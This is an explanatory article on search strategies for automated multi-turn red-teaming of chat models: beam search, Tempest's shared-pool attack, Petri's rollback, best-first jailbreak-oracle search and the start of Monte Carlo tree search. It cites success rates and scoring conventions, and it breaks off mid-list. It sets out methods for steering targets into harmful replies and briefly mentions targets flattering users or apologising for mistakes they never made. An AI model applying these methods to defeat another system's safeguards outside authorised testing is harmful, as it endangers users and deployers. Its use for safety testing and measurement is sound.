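# Search strategies and scoring rules for multi-turn red-teaming of conversational models

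## A red-teaming conversation as a search problem

Red-teaming means attacking a system with permission, to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. The term comes from military strategy, where a "red" team challenged the plans of a defending force, according to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Red Teaming*. The US standards agency NIST defines AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*. With language models, most of that effort goes into writing prompts and reading replies. *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes this as narrower than red-teaming in cybersecurity and closer to stress testing. Automated red-teaming, in this narrower sense, uses a second language model to write the prompts, which can hold thousands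 of conversations with the model under test.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two purposes of red-teaming. One is an existence proof, where one bad transcript is already a result. The other is measurement, where the result is a rate that someone will compare with another rate. A clever search for bad conversations helps with the existence proof but makes the rate harder to interpret, because the rate then depends on how hard the tester searched.

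### The attacker, the target and the judge

An attacker, a target and a judge take turns. The attacker receives a description of the behaviour to look for and the conversation so far, and writes the next user turn. In audits of general behaviour, which look for things like flattery or blackmail as well as harmful instructions, the attacker is usually called the auditor. The target, the model under test, reads the conversation without that description and replies. The judge then reads the reply, or the whole conversation, and returns a label or a number. The judge can be another language model, a trained classifier or a simple rule. The loop repeats until the judge reports a failure or the conversation reaches its turn limit, T.

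In the usual black-box setting, the attacker sees only the target's text, not its weights or internal states, and may or may not see the judge's scores.

One task in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the loop with a fairly mild failure. The target answers a question correctly, the attacker disputes the answer, and the judge checks whether the target then apologises for a mistake it never made. Because the failure is abandoning an earlier answer, it takes at least two turns to appear.

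Huang and colleagues found that writing such exchanges down once and reusing them soon stops working. Newer models score almost perfectly on fixed multi-turn tests from early 2024, but attackers that learn from the target's replies still find failures. With a few thousand queries per task, these adaptive attacks succeeded on average in 45%, 19% and 77% of attempts on three tasks where the fixed tests found few or no failures.

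### Why single prompts are not enough

Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, measured how much a conversation adds to its opening prompt. They began with 1,485 opening prompts in seven categories of harm, including self-injury, privacy and misinformation. People wrote 117 of the prompts for the study, 178 came from a public benchmark, and language models generated the rest. The six target models, all from 2024, were four Llama models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, Mistral Large 2 and Command R+. They received the prompts in English, Spanish, French, German, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. An open model, Mixtral-8x7B, wrote each following user turn in English, and software translated the messages in both directions. Every conversation ran for five turns, with one candidate per turn and no search. Claude Sonnet 3.5 labelled the replies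 safe or unsafe.

In English, the four larger targets produced an unsafe reply in 21% of conversations after one turn and in 36% after five, a relative rise of 71%. Including the two smallest Llama models raises those figures to 23.6% and 40.9%. In Japanese, the rate for the four larger targets rose from 34% to 62% over the same turns. Most of the increase came early, with the second turn raising the rate by 30 to 40% and the fifth by only 5 to 7%. *SafeMT* (2025) reports a roughly similar pattern for models that also take images, with more harmful responses in longer dialogues.

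Singhania and colleagues counted a conversation as failed at turn t if the judge flagged any reply up to and including that turn. The failure rate can therefore only rise, and a five-turn conversation gives the target five chances to fail. *TRACE* (2026) shows that if the chance of an unsafe reply is at least $p$ at each turn that follows a clean record, the chance of a clean conversation after $T$ turns is at most $(1-p)^T$. With $p$ at 5%, at least 23% of conversations fail within five turns and at least 46% within twelve, even if the target is no weaker at the end than at the start. Repetition alone can have a very large effect, even without a conversation. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each of 160 prompts from an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, at a setting that makes replies highly random. For 83% of the prompts, at least one of the 50 replies counted as a success.

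So the rise from 21% to 36% combines the effect of extra attempts with any effect of the accumulated context. Running five fresh single-turn attempts per opening prompt would separate the two. Other results come closer to isolating the effect of context. *MultiBreak* (2026) tests the same harmful intents with one adversarial prompt and with one conversation, and finds that the conversations expose more failures. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical dialogues, scores each turn separately, so its scores could rise or fall between turns. The median safety score, where high means safe, fell from about 9.5 at the first turn to 6.5 at the second and 5.5 at the third. Part of that fall may come from later user turns asking for more. Still, these results together strongly suggest that single-turn tests are not enough.

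A single-turn test can also rank models in the wrong order. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), the single-turn and multi-turn rankings correlate at 0.73, but GLM-4-32B rises from sixth on isolated requests to first in conversations, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite drops from third to eighth.

In the multilingual study, about 29% of conversations across all targets and languages opened with a refusal. Only 6.6% of those led to an unsafe reply, against 54.7% of conversations overall. Singhania and colleagues attribute the gap to the refusal staying in the context for the rest of the conversation. Some of the gap probably comes from the opening prompts, since prompts that draw a refusal are likely to touch topics where the target is harder to attack. Either way, an attacker that had read the first reply could have used the other four turns better elsewhere.

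### The tree of possible conversations

Choosing where to use turns is a sequential decision problem, which reinforcement learning typically describes as a Markov decision process with four parts. *There are Levels to It* (2025) described red-teaming dialogue this way, and Jao and Lampinen (2026) later used the same description to set up a search in *Value Probes*.

- **State.** The conversation so far, $s_t = (s_0, u_1, y_1, \dots, u_t, y_t)$. Here $s_0$ is the opening scenario, $u_i$ is the attacker's i-th user turn and $y_i$ is the target's reply to it.
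- **Action.** The next user turn, $u_{t+1}$.
- **Random reply.** The target draws $y_{t+1}$ from a probability distribution that depends on $s_t$ and $u_{t+1}$. The same user turn can get a refusal on one occasion and an answer on the next.
- **Reward.** The severity score, $r_{t+1}$, which the judge gives to the new reply.

"Markov" means that the future depends on the past only through the current state. That condition holds almost by construction here, because the state contains the entire transcript, which is a chat model's only input. A tester who controls the transcript can therefore return to any earlier point by resending the conversation up to that point, and then try a different user turn.

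Those alternatives form a tree whose root is the opening scenario. Each node below the root is one user turn with the target's reply, and each branch is a partial conversation from the opening to its latest reply. If the attacker proposes k user turns at every node and the target answers each of them once, there are $k^T$ possible conversations of T turns. The tree then has $k + k^2 + \dots + k^T$ nodes below the root, and each requires one target call (a request to the target for a reply).

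| Candidates per branch (k) | Turn limit (T) | Complete paths | Target calls for the whole tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 32 | 62 |
| 4 | 3 | 64 | 84 |
| 4 | 5 | 1,024 | 1,364 |
| 2 | 12 | 4,096 | 8,190 |
| 4 | 12 | 16,777,216 | 22,369,620 |

Jao and Lampinen use two candidates per turn, about the fewest that offer any choice, and twelve turns, an ordinary conversation length. They allow 96 target calls per audit. Exploring the whole tree would take 8,190 target calls for one scenario, plus 8,190 judge calls if the judge scores every node.

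These counts understate the size of the tree because they assume one reply per user turn. Replies are random, so a tester has to send a turn more than once to learn how the model usually responds. Sending each of two candidates three times gives six children per node and more than two billion paths over twelve turns. The k candidates are also a small sample of everything a user could type. Every multi-turn test at these depths therefore leaves most of the tree unexplored, and the tester needs a rule for choosing which part to explore.

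### Severity scores and their scales

That rule requires a way to compare branches. Binary "safe" or "unsafe" labels are enough for counting failures, as in the multilingual study, but they help little mid-search, when most branches have not failed yet and so have the same label. Search procedures therefore tend to use graded severity scores.

Scoring scales vary in range and direction. A scale from 0 to 3 might label replies as appropriate, borderline, clearly unsafe or severe. Scales from 1 to 5 are common in work on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its refusals. Others run from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, and Jao and Lampinen use 0 to 1. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) lists scorers that guide an attack while it runs. One stops the attack at a score of 80 or above, evidently out of 100, and another only at 5, the top of its range. In *JMedEthicBench*, a high score means a safe reply rather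 than an unsafe one.

Most of these numbers are ordered labels. A reply with a score of 3 is worse than a reply with a score of 2, but the step from 2 to 3 need not be as large as the step from 0 to 1. Replacing the labels 0, 1, 2, 3 with 0, 1, 5, 20 would keep the order and lose none of the judge's information. It would not affect which of two replies scores higher, but it could change which of two sets of replies has the higher total or average. *LLaVAShield* (2025) converts a judge score $s$ into $(s-1)/4$, which maps 1 to 0, 3 to 0.5 and 5 to 1. The conversion suits a search algorithm that averages results, but it treats a reply scored 3 as half as bad as one scored 5. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), which compares judges with quite different outputs, avoids this assumption by testing whether each judge scores harmful responses above harmless ones.

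A longer scale does not fix this. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that a language-model judge's scores are not fully consistent across scales. Over six benchmarks, the judges agreed most with human raters on a scale from 0 to 5 and least on one from 0 to 10. A score of 74 out of 100 may well carry no more information than a 4 out of 5.

### Proposing, keeping and reporting

A tester who cannot explore the whole tree makes three separate choices: which continuations the attacker proposes, which branches to keep, and how to report the finished search. Published methods usually bundle these choices, so it is hard to tell why one method beats another.

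*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) splits five published attack methods into interchangeable modules and compares them with the number of turns, retries and target calls held fixed. Changing the budget or the judge substantially changed the ranking of the methods. With both held constant, the module that writes the user turns accounted for most of the remaining variation in success. Flow control, which decides whether to continue, retry, restart or stop, gave moderate gains. Better search therefore also depends on better user turns, because a selection rule can only choose among the continuations it receives.

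To choose which branches to continue, a search needs a number to rank them by and a rule for how many to keep. Jao and Lampinen treat these as independent, so the same search can run on a judge's scores, on a prediction or on random picks. The ranking number can also differ from the one in the final report. In their audits, a separate judge scores every node after the search, and the result is the peak score, which is the highest severity found anywhere in the search.

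Reporting the peak is one convention among several. *SEMA-Auto* argues for scoring only the last turn, because counting a success at any turn gives one attack many attempts, and an attacker that can't tell when it has succeeded finds failures by chance. This seems right for comparing attack methods, but it is too strict for proving that a failure exists, since a harmful reply at turn 3 is harmful whether or not the attacker noticed it. Readers need to know how many attempts produced the reported result. Chouldechova and colleagues analyze a published comparison in which one side had 392 attempts per prompt and the other had one. A prompt that succeeds 1% of the time on a single try succeeds at least once in 392 independent tries with probability $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. Reporting a search's best node also selects the best of many attempts, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

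The simplest rule for choosing which continuations to keep is greedy selection. At each turn, the attacker proposes k user turns, the target answers each, the judge scores the replies, and only the highest-scoring continuation stays in the conversation. Over T turns, this requires k × T target calls, which is 24 for two candidates and twelve turns. But in that example, the first decision removes 2,048 of the 4,096 complete paths after comparing only one reply to each candidate.

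Suppose two branches open with replies that score 1 and 0 on the scale from 0 to 3. Greedy selection keeps the branch that scored 1. If both continuations of that branch score 1 again because the target now responds more cautiously, greedy selection reports a peak of 1. It misses the 3 that the discarded branch, which had only established some harmless background, would have reached on the next turn. This can happen in practice because many multi-turn attacks rely on early turns that look harmless and would get a low score from any judge that reads only the latest reply. Keeping both branches for one more turn would have found the 3. Beam search extends this idea by carrying a fixed number of branches forward at every turn.

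## Beam search over conversations, step by step

Jao and Lampinen credit beam search to Bruce Lowerre's 1976 thesis on speech recognition. It is most familiar from text generation, where a program builds a sentence word by word and keeps a fixed number of the most likely partial sentences at each step. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that beam search consistently finds more likely sentences than greedy selection but does not guarantee the most likely one. In red-teaming, the program builds a conversation instead of a sentence, and each step adds a user turn and the target's reply instead of a word. It usually ranks the partial conversations by some form of severity rather than likelihood.

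### The algorithm

The tester chooses a beam width b, a number of candidates per branch k and a turn limit T. The search then runs as follows.

```
live = [opening scenario]
worst_found = nothing yet

for turn 1 to T:
    children = []
    for each branch in live:
        attacker writes k different user turns
        for each user turn:
            target replies to branch + user turn     (one target call)
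            child = branch + user turn + reply
            give child a ranking score
            add child to children
            if this reply is the most severe so far:
                worst_found = child
    live = the b children with the highest ranking scores

return worst_found
```

The procedure is the same for any ranking score. The search records the most severe reply separately because the child containing it can drop out of the beam. The most severe child always survives its turn if the ranking score is the severity of the latest reply, but it may be dropped if the score is a running total of severity scores or a prediction.

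At each turn, the search compares only conversations of equal length. Earlier rankings don't carry over, so the search drops a branch that ranked first at turn 3 if the continuations of other branches all score higher at turn 4. Jao and Lampinen point out that the auditor therefore doesn't have to decide when a branch has stopped working and only has to write user turns.

With b live branches, each turn takes b × k target calls, and the whole search takes b × k × T. Jao and Lampinen keep four branches alive, which gives their 96 calls. That count assumes four live branches from the start. A search that starts from a single opening has two children at turn 1 and four at turn 2, so it takes 86 calls with the same settings.

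A beam width of 1 is greedy selection. With the same k and T, a width of 2,048 keeps every branch through turn 11 and so explores the whole tree. All practical widths are near the low end of that range.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge scores replies from 0 to 10, the attacker tries two user turns per branch, and the search ranks branches by the score of the latest reply. The two openings, A and B, lead to these scores:

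| Opening | Score at turn 1 | Scores of its two continuations at turn 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 and 3 |
| B | 3 | 5 and 9 |

Greedy selection tries both openings, keeps A because 4 beats 3, and tries A's two continuations. It stops after 4 target calls with a peak score of 4. Beam search with a width of 2 keeps both openings and tries all four continuations, so it finds the continuation of B that scores 9 after 6 target calls. Greedy selection could use two extra calls to try more continuations of A, but it would match that result only if one of them also scored 9 or higher, because it never returns to B.

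Now suppose the attacker also writes a third opening, C, and the conversation runs for three turns. C gets a harmless reply that scores 0. Its continuations score 1 and 0 at turn 2, and the one that scored 1 leads to a 10 at turn 3. With a width of 2, the search keeps A and B at turn 1 and drops C, so it never reaches the 10. Ranking by the maximum or the running total would also drop C, because all three rules give the same score after one turn.

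A slightly wider beam still drops C's better continuation. With a width of 3, C survives turn 1, but at turn 2 the search keeps the branches that scored 9, 5 and 4. A width of 4 adds the branch that scored 3. C's better continuation reaches turn 3 only with a width of 5, and at that width the search makes 19 of the 21 target calls that the whole tree would take. So beam search can keep a branch that is slightly behind, like B, but a branch that starts with the lowest score may need a beam nearly as wide as the tree.

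### From chatbot replies to red-teaming

Researchers used beam search over turns with ordinary chatbots before red-teamers adopted it. Kulikov, Lee and Cho (2019), in *Multi-Turn Beam Search for Neural Dialogue Modeling*, argued that standard beam search is greedy at the scale of a conversation. It finds a likely next reply but ignores what the other person might say afterwards, so the reply can lead to an awkward exchange.

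The method looks ahead before the chatbot answers. The chatbot first uses ordinary beam search over words to draft several candidate replies, say ten. A second model, which stands in for the human partner, drafts ten answers to each candidate. This gives 100 two-part exchanges, and the search keeps the ten most likely. It repeats the process for a set number of look-ahead steps. It then picks the exchange with the highest overall probability and sends only the first reply to the real person.

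Kulikov and colleagues tried three stand-ins for the unknown human partner. Each chatbot and each person had a persona, a few lines of description with details such as owning two dogs. One stand-in had no persona, another had the chatbot's, and the third had the person's. People then chatted with each version of the system and rated it from 0 to 3, with 50 conversations per version.

Ordinary beam search with a width of 10 received a rating of 1.67. Widening it to 100 lowered the rating to 1.45, and Kulikov and colleagues found that the top replies in wide beams were often short and generic. Looking four steps ahead at a width of 10, with the stand-in that used the chatbot's own persona, raised the rating to 1.98. The rating fell to 1.86 when looking eight steps ahead, perhaps because the training conversations averaged fewer than seven turns. Each rating has a standard deviation of 0.16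 to 0.19, so the gain of 0.31 over ordinary beam search is only a little larger than the uncertainty in the difference between two ratings. Kulikov and colleagues call the improvement significant, but the evidence for it seems only suggestive. Giving the stand-in the person's real persona made almost no difference at four steps, with a rating of 1.96.

Red-teaming doesn't need a model to simulate the conversation partner, because the target itself can answer every candidate message. This avoids errors from modeling the partner incorrectly. A tester who controls the transcript can also keep several real conversations going without committing to one, whereas a chatbot talking to a person has to choose one reply before it sees the next answer.

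The drop from 1.67 to 1.45 is still a warning for red-teamers. A wider search finds conversations with higher ranking scores, but if the score measures the wrong thing, those conversations may be worse by the standard that matters. Like red-teaming searches, the 2019 method is also limited by its proposals, because it can only send a reply that was among its first candidates.

Tree of Attacks came between the two, and Jao and Lampinen call it the closest analogue to beam search with a language-model judge. It branches and prunes rewrites of a single prompt rather than turns of a conversation. Later work applied tree search to conversations, and *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) also uses pruned dialogue trees to train the attacker.

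### Tempest

*Tempest* (Zhou and Arel, 2025) describes a beam search over conversations that extends the plain algorithm with a rule for discarding safe branches and a pool of information that all branches share. According to the acknowledgements, an AI system called Zochi came up with the hypothesis, ran the experiments and wrote the paper, and human experts checked the code and results.

The paper's symbols are easy to confuse with the ones used here. Its B is the number of user turns tried from each branch, which is k here, and its K is the number of branches kept, which is b here. Its γ is the judge's score from 0 to 10, which is the severity score $r_t$ here, and its Γ is the running total, or cumulative severity.

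Tempest starts with one empty conversation and an empty pool. At each turn, up to a limit of five, it takes the live branches one at a time:

1. The attacker reads the branch and the shared pool, then writes k user turns.
2. The target replies to each, and the judge scores the reply. A 0 means a safe reply or a refusal, and a 10 means a fully harmful one. Zhou and Arel call anything in between "partial compliance".
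3. The search adds the score to the branch's running total.
4. If the score is above 0, the search adds information from the reply to the shared pool.
5. If the score is 10, the search records a success and may stop.

Tempest expands every live branch, then ranks the children by running total and keeps the best b. A branch can therefore survive on points from earlier turns even if its latest reply was a refusal. Zhou and Arel report near-perfect success rates for this procedure on older models such as GPT-4.

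The text of Tempest also describes a discard rule, missing from its pseudocode, that drops branches that stay at 0 or show very little partial compliance. The pseudocode keeps a branch with a total of 0 if fewer than b children score higher, whereas the discard rule removes it even if its place stays empty. The text does not specify how many turns a branch may stay at 0. If the rule applied from the first turn, it would remove branch C in the worked example at any beam width, including the width of 5 that would otherwise have kept it.

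This makes sense if the early replies in a successful attack usually reveal some of what the attacker wants. It puts attacks that begin with a harmless exchange at a disadvantage, because their early replies are expected to score 0.

### What sharing does to the branches

In the plain algorithm, live branches affect each other only by competing for places in the beam. Tempest's pool also lets the attacker use the target's replies from one branch when writing in another, so if one branch gets partial compliance, the attacker can try something similar in all the others.

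Sharing saves branches from repeating each other's discoveries, but it also makes them more alike, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose two branches each have a 50% chance of success. If they are independent, at least one succeeds 75% of the time. If they always succeed or fail together, the figure is 50%. Sharing therefore has to raise each branch's chance of success enough to make up for the lost variety, which in this extreme case means from 50% to above 75%.

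Attempts also become harder to count, because five branches that read from the same pool are not independent. The order of the branches matters in Tempest because the pool changes during a turn. The last branch can use what the target revealed to the first branch in the same turn, while the first branch has to wait until the next turn to use what the others found. Expanding all branches at the same time could give different results.

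The state of the search now includes the pool as well as the transcript, so two branches with identical transcripts can have different prospects if the pool held different information when the attacker reached them. A transcript that ends in a harmful reply still proves that the target can give one, since the target saw only its own conversation. But the pool does affect any rate that treats the branches as separate trials.

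### Survivors that are near-copies

Branches can become alike even without a shared pool. In the worked example, the two highest scores at turn 2 are 9 and 5, and both come from B. With a width of 2, the search drops all descendants of A and from then on explores two versions of the same conversation.

*Comparison of Diverse Decoding Methods from Conditional Language Models* (Ippolito, Kriz and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in text generation. When one partial sentence scores far above the rest, all the survivors at the next step can be its children. The finished sentences often differ only in punctuation or small changes in word form. Searches over conversations can also produce duplicates because an attacker can write the same request in different words. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025) reports that trees sampled from language models inevitably contain states with equivalent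 meaning, and that search algorithms waste effort by treating them as separate.

One remedy is to limit how many children of the same parent may survive. A red-teaming search already has such a limit, since no parent has more than k children. With a width of 4 and two candidates per branch, the survivors at any turn have at least two different parents. But those parents can be siblings, so all four survivors may share everything except their last two turns.

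This may be why a cap did so little in the tests by Ippolito and colleagues. They generated ten replies to each of 100 film-dialogue prompts and measured variety as the number of distinct two-word sequences divided by the total number of words. Ordinary beam search scored 0.45, and a cap of three children per parent scored 0.46. Rerunning the search while forbidding partial sentences it had already explored raised variety to 0.74, but the share of replies that people rated as adequate fell from 62% to 52%. A method that rewarded differences in wording scored 0.37, lower than ordinary beam search.

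These figures come from small 2019 models and searches over words, so the effect sizes probably won't carry over. The trade-off between variety and quality seems more likely to. For conversations, a useful measure of variety also has to compare meaning, because counting words would treat two paraphrases of one request as different approaches. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for software agents that operate websites. It gives the model different background information for each candidate action, then merges equivalent ones before doing further work on them.

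### Slow starters

The loss of branch C is harder to fix. Most of the evidence on early pruning comes from mathematical reasoning, where a search extends partial solutions step by step and a trained verifier model scores each one.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with sampling many complete solutions. They measured how often at least one solution was correct, which is close to what a red-teamer wants from a search. Beam search did better when each method produced a single solution, but repeated sampling overtook it in every setting they tested as the number of solutions grew. With one type of verifier on grade-school problems, beam search was more than 20% ahead at one solution, behind at 16 and about 5% behind at 32. On competition problems, it ended nearly 30% behind.

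To find out why, they ran searches with eight live branches and eight candidates per branch. They completed each partial solution several times to see whether it could still lead to a correct answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, depending on the model and the problems, the search had generated workable partial solutions but pruned them all. Repeated sampling avoids this error because it prunes nothing.

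Early scores seem to be the least reliable. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that a verifier's scores correlated with correctness at about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Beam search was the most accurate of the tree searches in that study, perhaps because it tolerates a few weak steps. Still, none of the tree searches beat sampling complete solutions and using the verifier to choose one, which takes less compute.

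A wider beam helps with random scoring errors. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, note that greedy selection fails if one dead end outranks every workable branch, while a beam of width b fails only if b dead ends do so at the same turn. They conclude that width reduces this failure but doesn't eliminate it. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives examples in which the necessary width grows exponentially with the number of steps. In one twelve-step example, every beam of width 32 or less has lost all branches with the right first step by the halfway point. These are worst cases built to make a theoretical point, and ordinary conversations may be much easier to search.

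Red-teaming differs from these results in why promising branches get low scores. In mathematics, a low score for a workable partial solution is a verifier error, which a better verifier would fix. When a red-teaming judge gives a harmless opening a 0, the score is correct because the reply is harmless, so more accurate judging won't keep that branch in the search. The severity of the latest reply is a poor predictor of what comes later. For this reason, slow starters are probably a bigger problem for red-teaming than for mathematics. However, a target may fail in many different ways, so the search can still succeed after losing one branch.

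Joo and Klabjan's remedy is to choose which branches to keep for both high scores and variety, so that one scoring error is less likely to remove every branch of a promising kind. In their mathematical tests, this improved ordinary verifier-guided search by 17% to 35% on average, with no retraining. In red-teaming, it could keep a branch like C if C was clearly different from A and B. A simpler option is to postpone pruning. With two candidates per branch, keeping everything through turn 3 takes 14 target calls and leaves eight branches, but this would save only branches whose scores rise before pruning begins.

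### Targets that cannot be copied or replayed

Beam search has to start several continuations from the same point, which is easy only if the tester can resend the transcript. Many products don't allow that. In an ordinary chat window, the user can type only the next message, and the company's server holds the rest of the conversation.

The tester could open a new chat and send the same user turns again, but the target may reply differently. Even at temperature 0, the setting that should always pick the most likely next word, commercial model interfaces do not reliably return the same text, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. A different reply early on can change the rest of the conversation, and the tester then cannot continue the one that the search scored and selected.

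Replaying also takes more target calls. Reaching a new node at turn 8 takes eight calls if the tester has to rebuild the first seven turns, but one if the tester can send the transcript. If every child needs a full replay, the total rises from $bkT$ to $bkT(T+1)/2$, which at Jao and Lampinen's settings is 624 calls instead of 96. Keeping the existing chats open and using each for one of its branch's candidates would reduce the total, but the other candidates would still need replays.

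Targets that act in the world are harder still, because an action may change something outside the transcript. Dihan and colleagues separate temporary changes on a website, such as scrolling, from lasting ones, such as submitting a form or deleting an item. Before their system returns to an earlier page, it repeats the necessary steps in a second browser tab and checks each page against a saved copy. If anything differs, it abandons the attempt. After an action that makes a lasting change, it marks all earlier states as invalid and starts a new search tree from the current page. In a beam search whose branches share one live environment, the first such action would leave only one branch.

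Simulating the environment avoids this. In Petri, the automated auditing tool that Jao and Lampinen use as their baseline, the auditor plays the environment as well as the user. An email that the target "sends" is then only text in the transcript, so the tester can copy it into as many branches as the search needs. With real accounts or a memory that carries over between chats, each branch needs its own isolated copy of the environment, or what happens in one branch can change how the target behaves in the next.

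## Restarts, rollback and Monte Carlo tree search

Beam search makes the same number of target calls at every turn. A tester with the same 96 calls could instead hold several separate conversations, back up and retry within one conversation, or use early results to choose where to use the next call.

### Independent restarts

The simplest alternative is to restart repeatedly without comparing branches. The tester runs a conversation to the turn limit, starts another from the same opening scenario, and repeats until the budget runs out. A judge then scores the finished transcripts, and the tester reports the worst. With a limit of twelve turns, 96 target calls are enough for eight conversations.

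Restarts need no score during the conversation, so a low-scoring opening like branch C gets as many turns as any other. The conversations can run at the same time. Restarts also work on products that don't let the tester copy or resend a transcript, because each attempt needs only a new chat. Because the attempts are independent, it is easier to estimate a failure rate from them than from branches that compete or share information.

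The earlier formula for repeated tries, $1-(1-p)^n$, assumes that all $n$ attempts have the same chance $p$ of success. Real gains are often smaller than the formula predicts. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* reports success rates for three multi-turn attack methods after one, three and five attempts per task, averaged over four targets. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the one-attempt rate.

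| Attack method | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | Predicted for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 22.6% | 38.5% | 45.1% | 72% |
| X-Teaming | 44.9% | 69.6% | 78.9% | 95% |
| DialTree | 85.1% | 98.6% | 99.5% | nearly 100% |

The shortfall probably arises because some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest. Its average is 45%, but five attempts raise that only to 50%, because every extra attempt on the second half fails. More restarts help when an attempt failed by chance, but not much when the attacker keeps trying an approach that doesn't work on that target.

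Restarts also waste calls. The attacker has to find a good opening again in each conversation, and a conversation that has clearly failed still runs to the turn limit. Shorter conversations reduce the waste, since 96 calls allow 19 conversations of five turns, but they can't reveal failures that take longer to appear.

### Rollback in one conversation

A restart discards the useful early turns along with the bad later ones. To keep the early turns, the tester can use rollback, which returns the conversation to an earlier point and continues it with a different user turn.

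In Petri, the auditor decides when to do this. The procedure, as Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes it, runs as follows:

1. The auditor receives a description of the scenario and plans the audit.
2. It writes the target's system message (its standing instructions), defines any simulated tools and sends the first user message.
3. After each reply, the auditor either continues or rolls back to an earlier checkpoint.
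4. A rollback removes the abandoned turns from the target's context, but the auditor still remembers them.
5. The audit ends when the auditor stops it or the conversation reaches the turn limit. Only then does the judge score the transcript.

In Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the default limit is 30 turns and rollback is on by default. The auditor can also restart from scratch, and Meridian Labs added an option to keep the simulated tools after a restart.

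The documentation's example is a user who shows signs of a manic episode and wants help with a rash plan. If the target objects, the auditor can go back and present the plan in milder terms to see whether the target still notices the warning signs.

Jao and Lampinen describe this as depth-first search, because the auditor follows one path until it seems to be failing and then backs up. It can return to any checkpoint and use what it learned on the abandoned branch. If the target objected to one detail, for example, the auditor knows which detail to change. Restarts lose that information, and plain beam search doesn't pass it between branches.

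This approach depends entirely on the auditor's judgement. The auditor may keep pushing a conversation that won't succeed, or abandon one just before it would have worked. It also follows only one branch at a time, so it can't compare two continuations before choosing. In Jao and Lampinen's tests, beam search reached higher peak scores than Petri for the same number of tokens.

Rollback can also mislead the auditor about why a reply changed. If the target refuses one wording and accepts another, the cause may be the new wording or random variation in the target's replies.

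A single Petri audit may therefore contain many attempts at the same turn. The judge reads all the branches in one timeline with the branch points marked. It also flags audits in which the auditor got stuck in a loop or failed to carry out the scenario, and Meridian Labs advises checking those flags before trusting the other scores.

### Best-first search

Best-first search replaces the auditor's judgement with a sorted list. The list holds every partial conversation that the search could still extend, and the search repeats three steps:

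1. Take the highest-scoring conversation off the list.
2. Have the attacker write k user turns for it, send each to the target and score the results.
3. Add the new conversations to the list.

Unlike beam search, best-first search leaves weak branches near the bottom of the list and can return to them later.

In the earlier worked example, branch C opened with a score of 0 but led to a 10 at turn 3. Best-first search never deletes C, but it extends every continuation of A and B first. It finds the 10 on its 18th or 19th target call, out of 21 for the whole tree. The beam that was wide enough to keep C also took 19 calls. With a budget of fewer than 18 calls, best-first search would miss the 10, just as it would if it had deleted C.

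The list also mixes conversations of different lengths, which makes some scores unsuitable. A running total can't fall as a conversation gets longer, so the children of the top branch always score at least as high as everything else on the list. The search then follows one branch to the turn limit before it tries another. Ranking by the highest score so far has the same effect. Ranking by the score of the latest reply lets the search leave a stalled branch, because that score can fall.

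In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) use best-first search for a narrower problem, which they call the jailbreak oracle problem. Their tree covers a single reply to a fixed prompt instead of a conversation, and each step adds one token (a word or part of a word). The search checks whether the model could produce a harmful reply with more than a minimum probability. Because any particular long reply is improbable, the minimum is lower for longer replies. In the main tests, it was one ten-thousandth of the expected probability of a reply of that length.

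The system first samples ten complete replies, since some prompts produce harmful replies without a search. If none is harmful, it starts the best-first search. To score a partial reply, it generates several continuations and averages a judge's scores for them.

A quick filter identifies refusals before the system sends them to the judge. The search gives these branches a very low score but keeps them on the list, because models often refuse at first and then comply later in the same reply. This rule also seems better for conversations than Tempest's, which discards branches that stay at 0. In the multilingual study, conversations that opened with a refusal rarely led to an unsafe reply, but some did, which justifies giving such branches low priority but not deleting them.

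Lin and colleagues tested eight open models on 128 prompts, with ten minutes of search per prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, the search found a harmful reply for 24.2% of prompts, while repeated sampling with the same number of tokens found one for 11.7%. The gain was smaller on most of the other models. On Llama 3.1 70B, the search found a harmful reply for 13.3% of prompts and repeated sampling for 10.9%, a difference of three prompts. They also tried beam search, which did worse than repeated sampling on five of the eight models. But their beam search kept the most likely partial replies rather than the most harmful ones, so the result is little evidence of how well beam search would work if it ranked replies by severity.

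A search that deletes nothing can in principle show that no harmful reply exists above the minimum probability, but it usually runs out of time. On Llama 3.1 8B, it timed out on about 70% of prompts and exhausted the possibilities on only about 6%. A search over conversations can't offer even that limited guarantee, because it covers only the user turns that the attacker wrote.

### Monte Carlo tree search

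The jailbreak oracle scores a branch by completing it several times and averaging the results. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) also samples completions, and it uses their results to choose which branch to try next. Each round has four steps.

1. **Selection.** Starting from the root, the search repeatedly follows the child with the best balance of good results and few visits, until it reaches a node with untried continuations.
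2. **Expansion.** The attacker writes a new user turn there, and the target replies.
3. **Simulation.** The attacker and target continue that conversation to its end without branching. This continuation is also called a playout.
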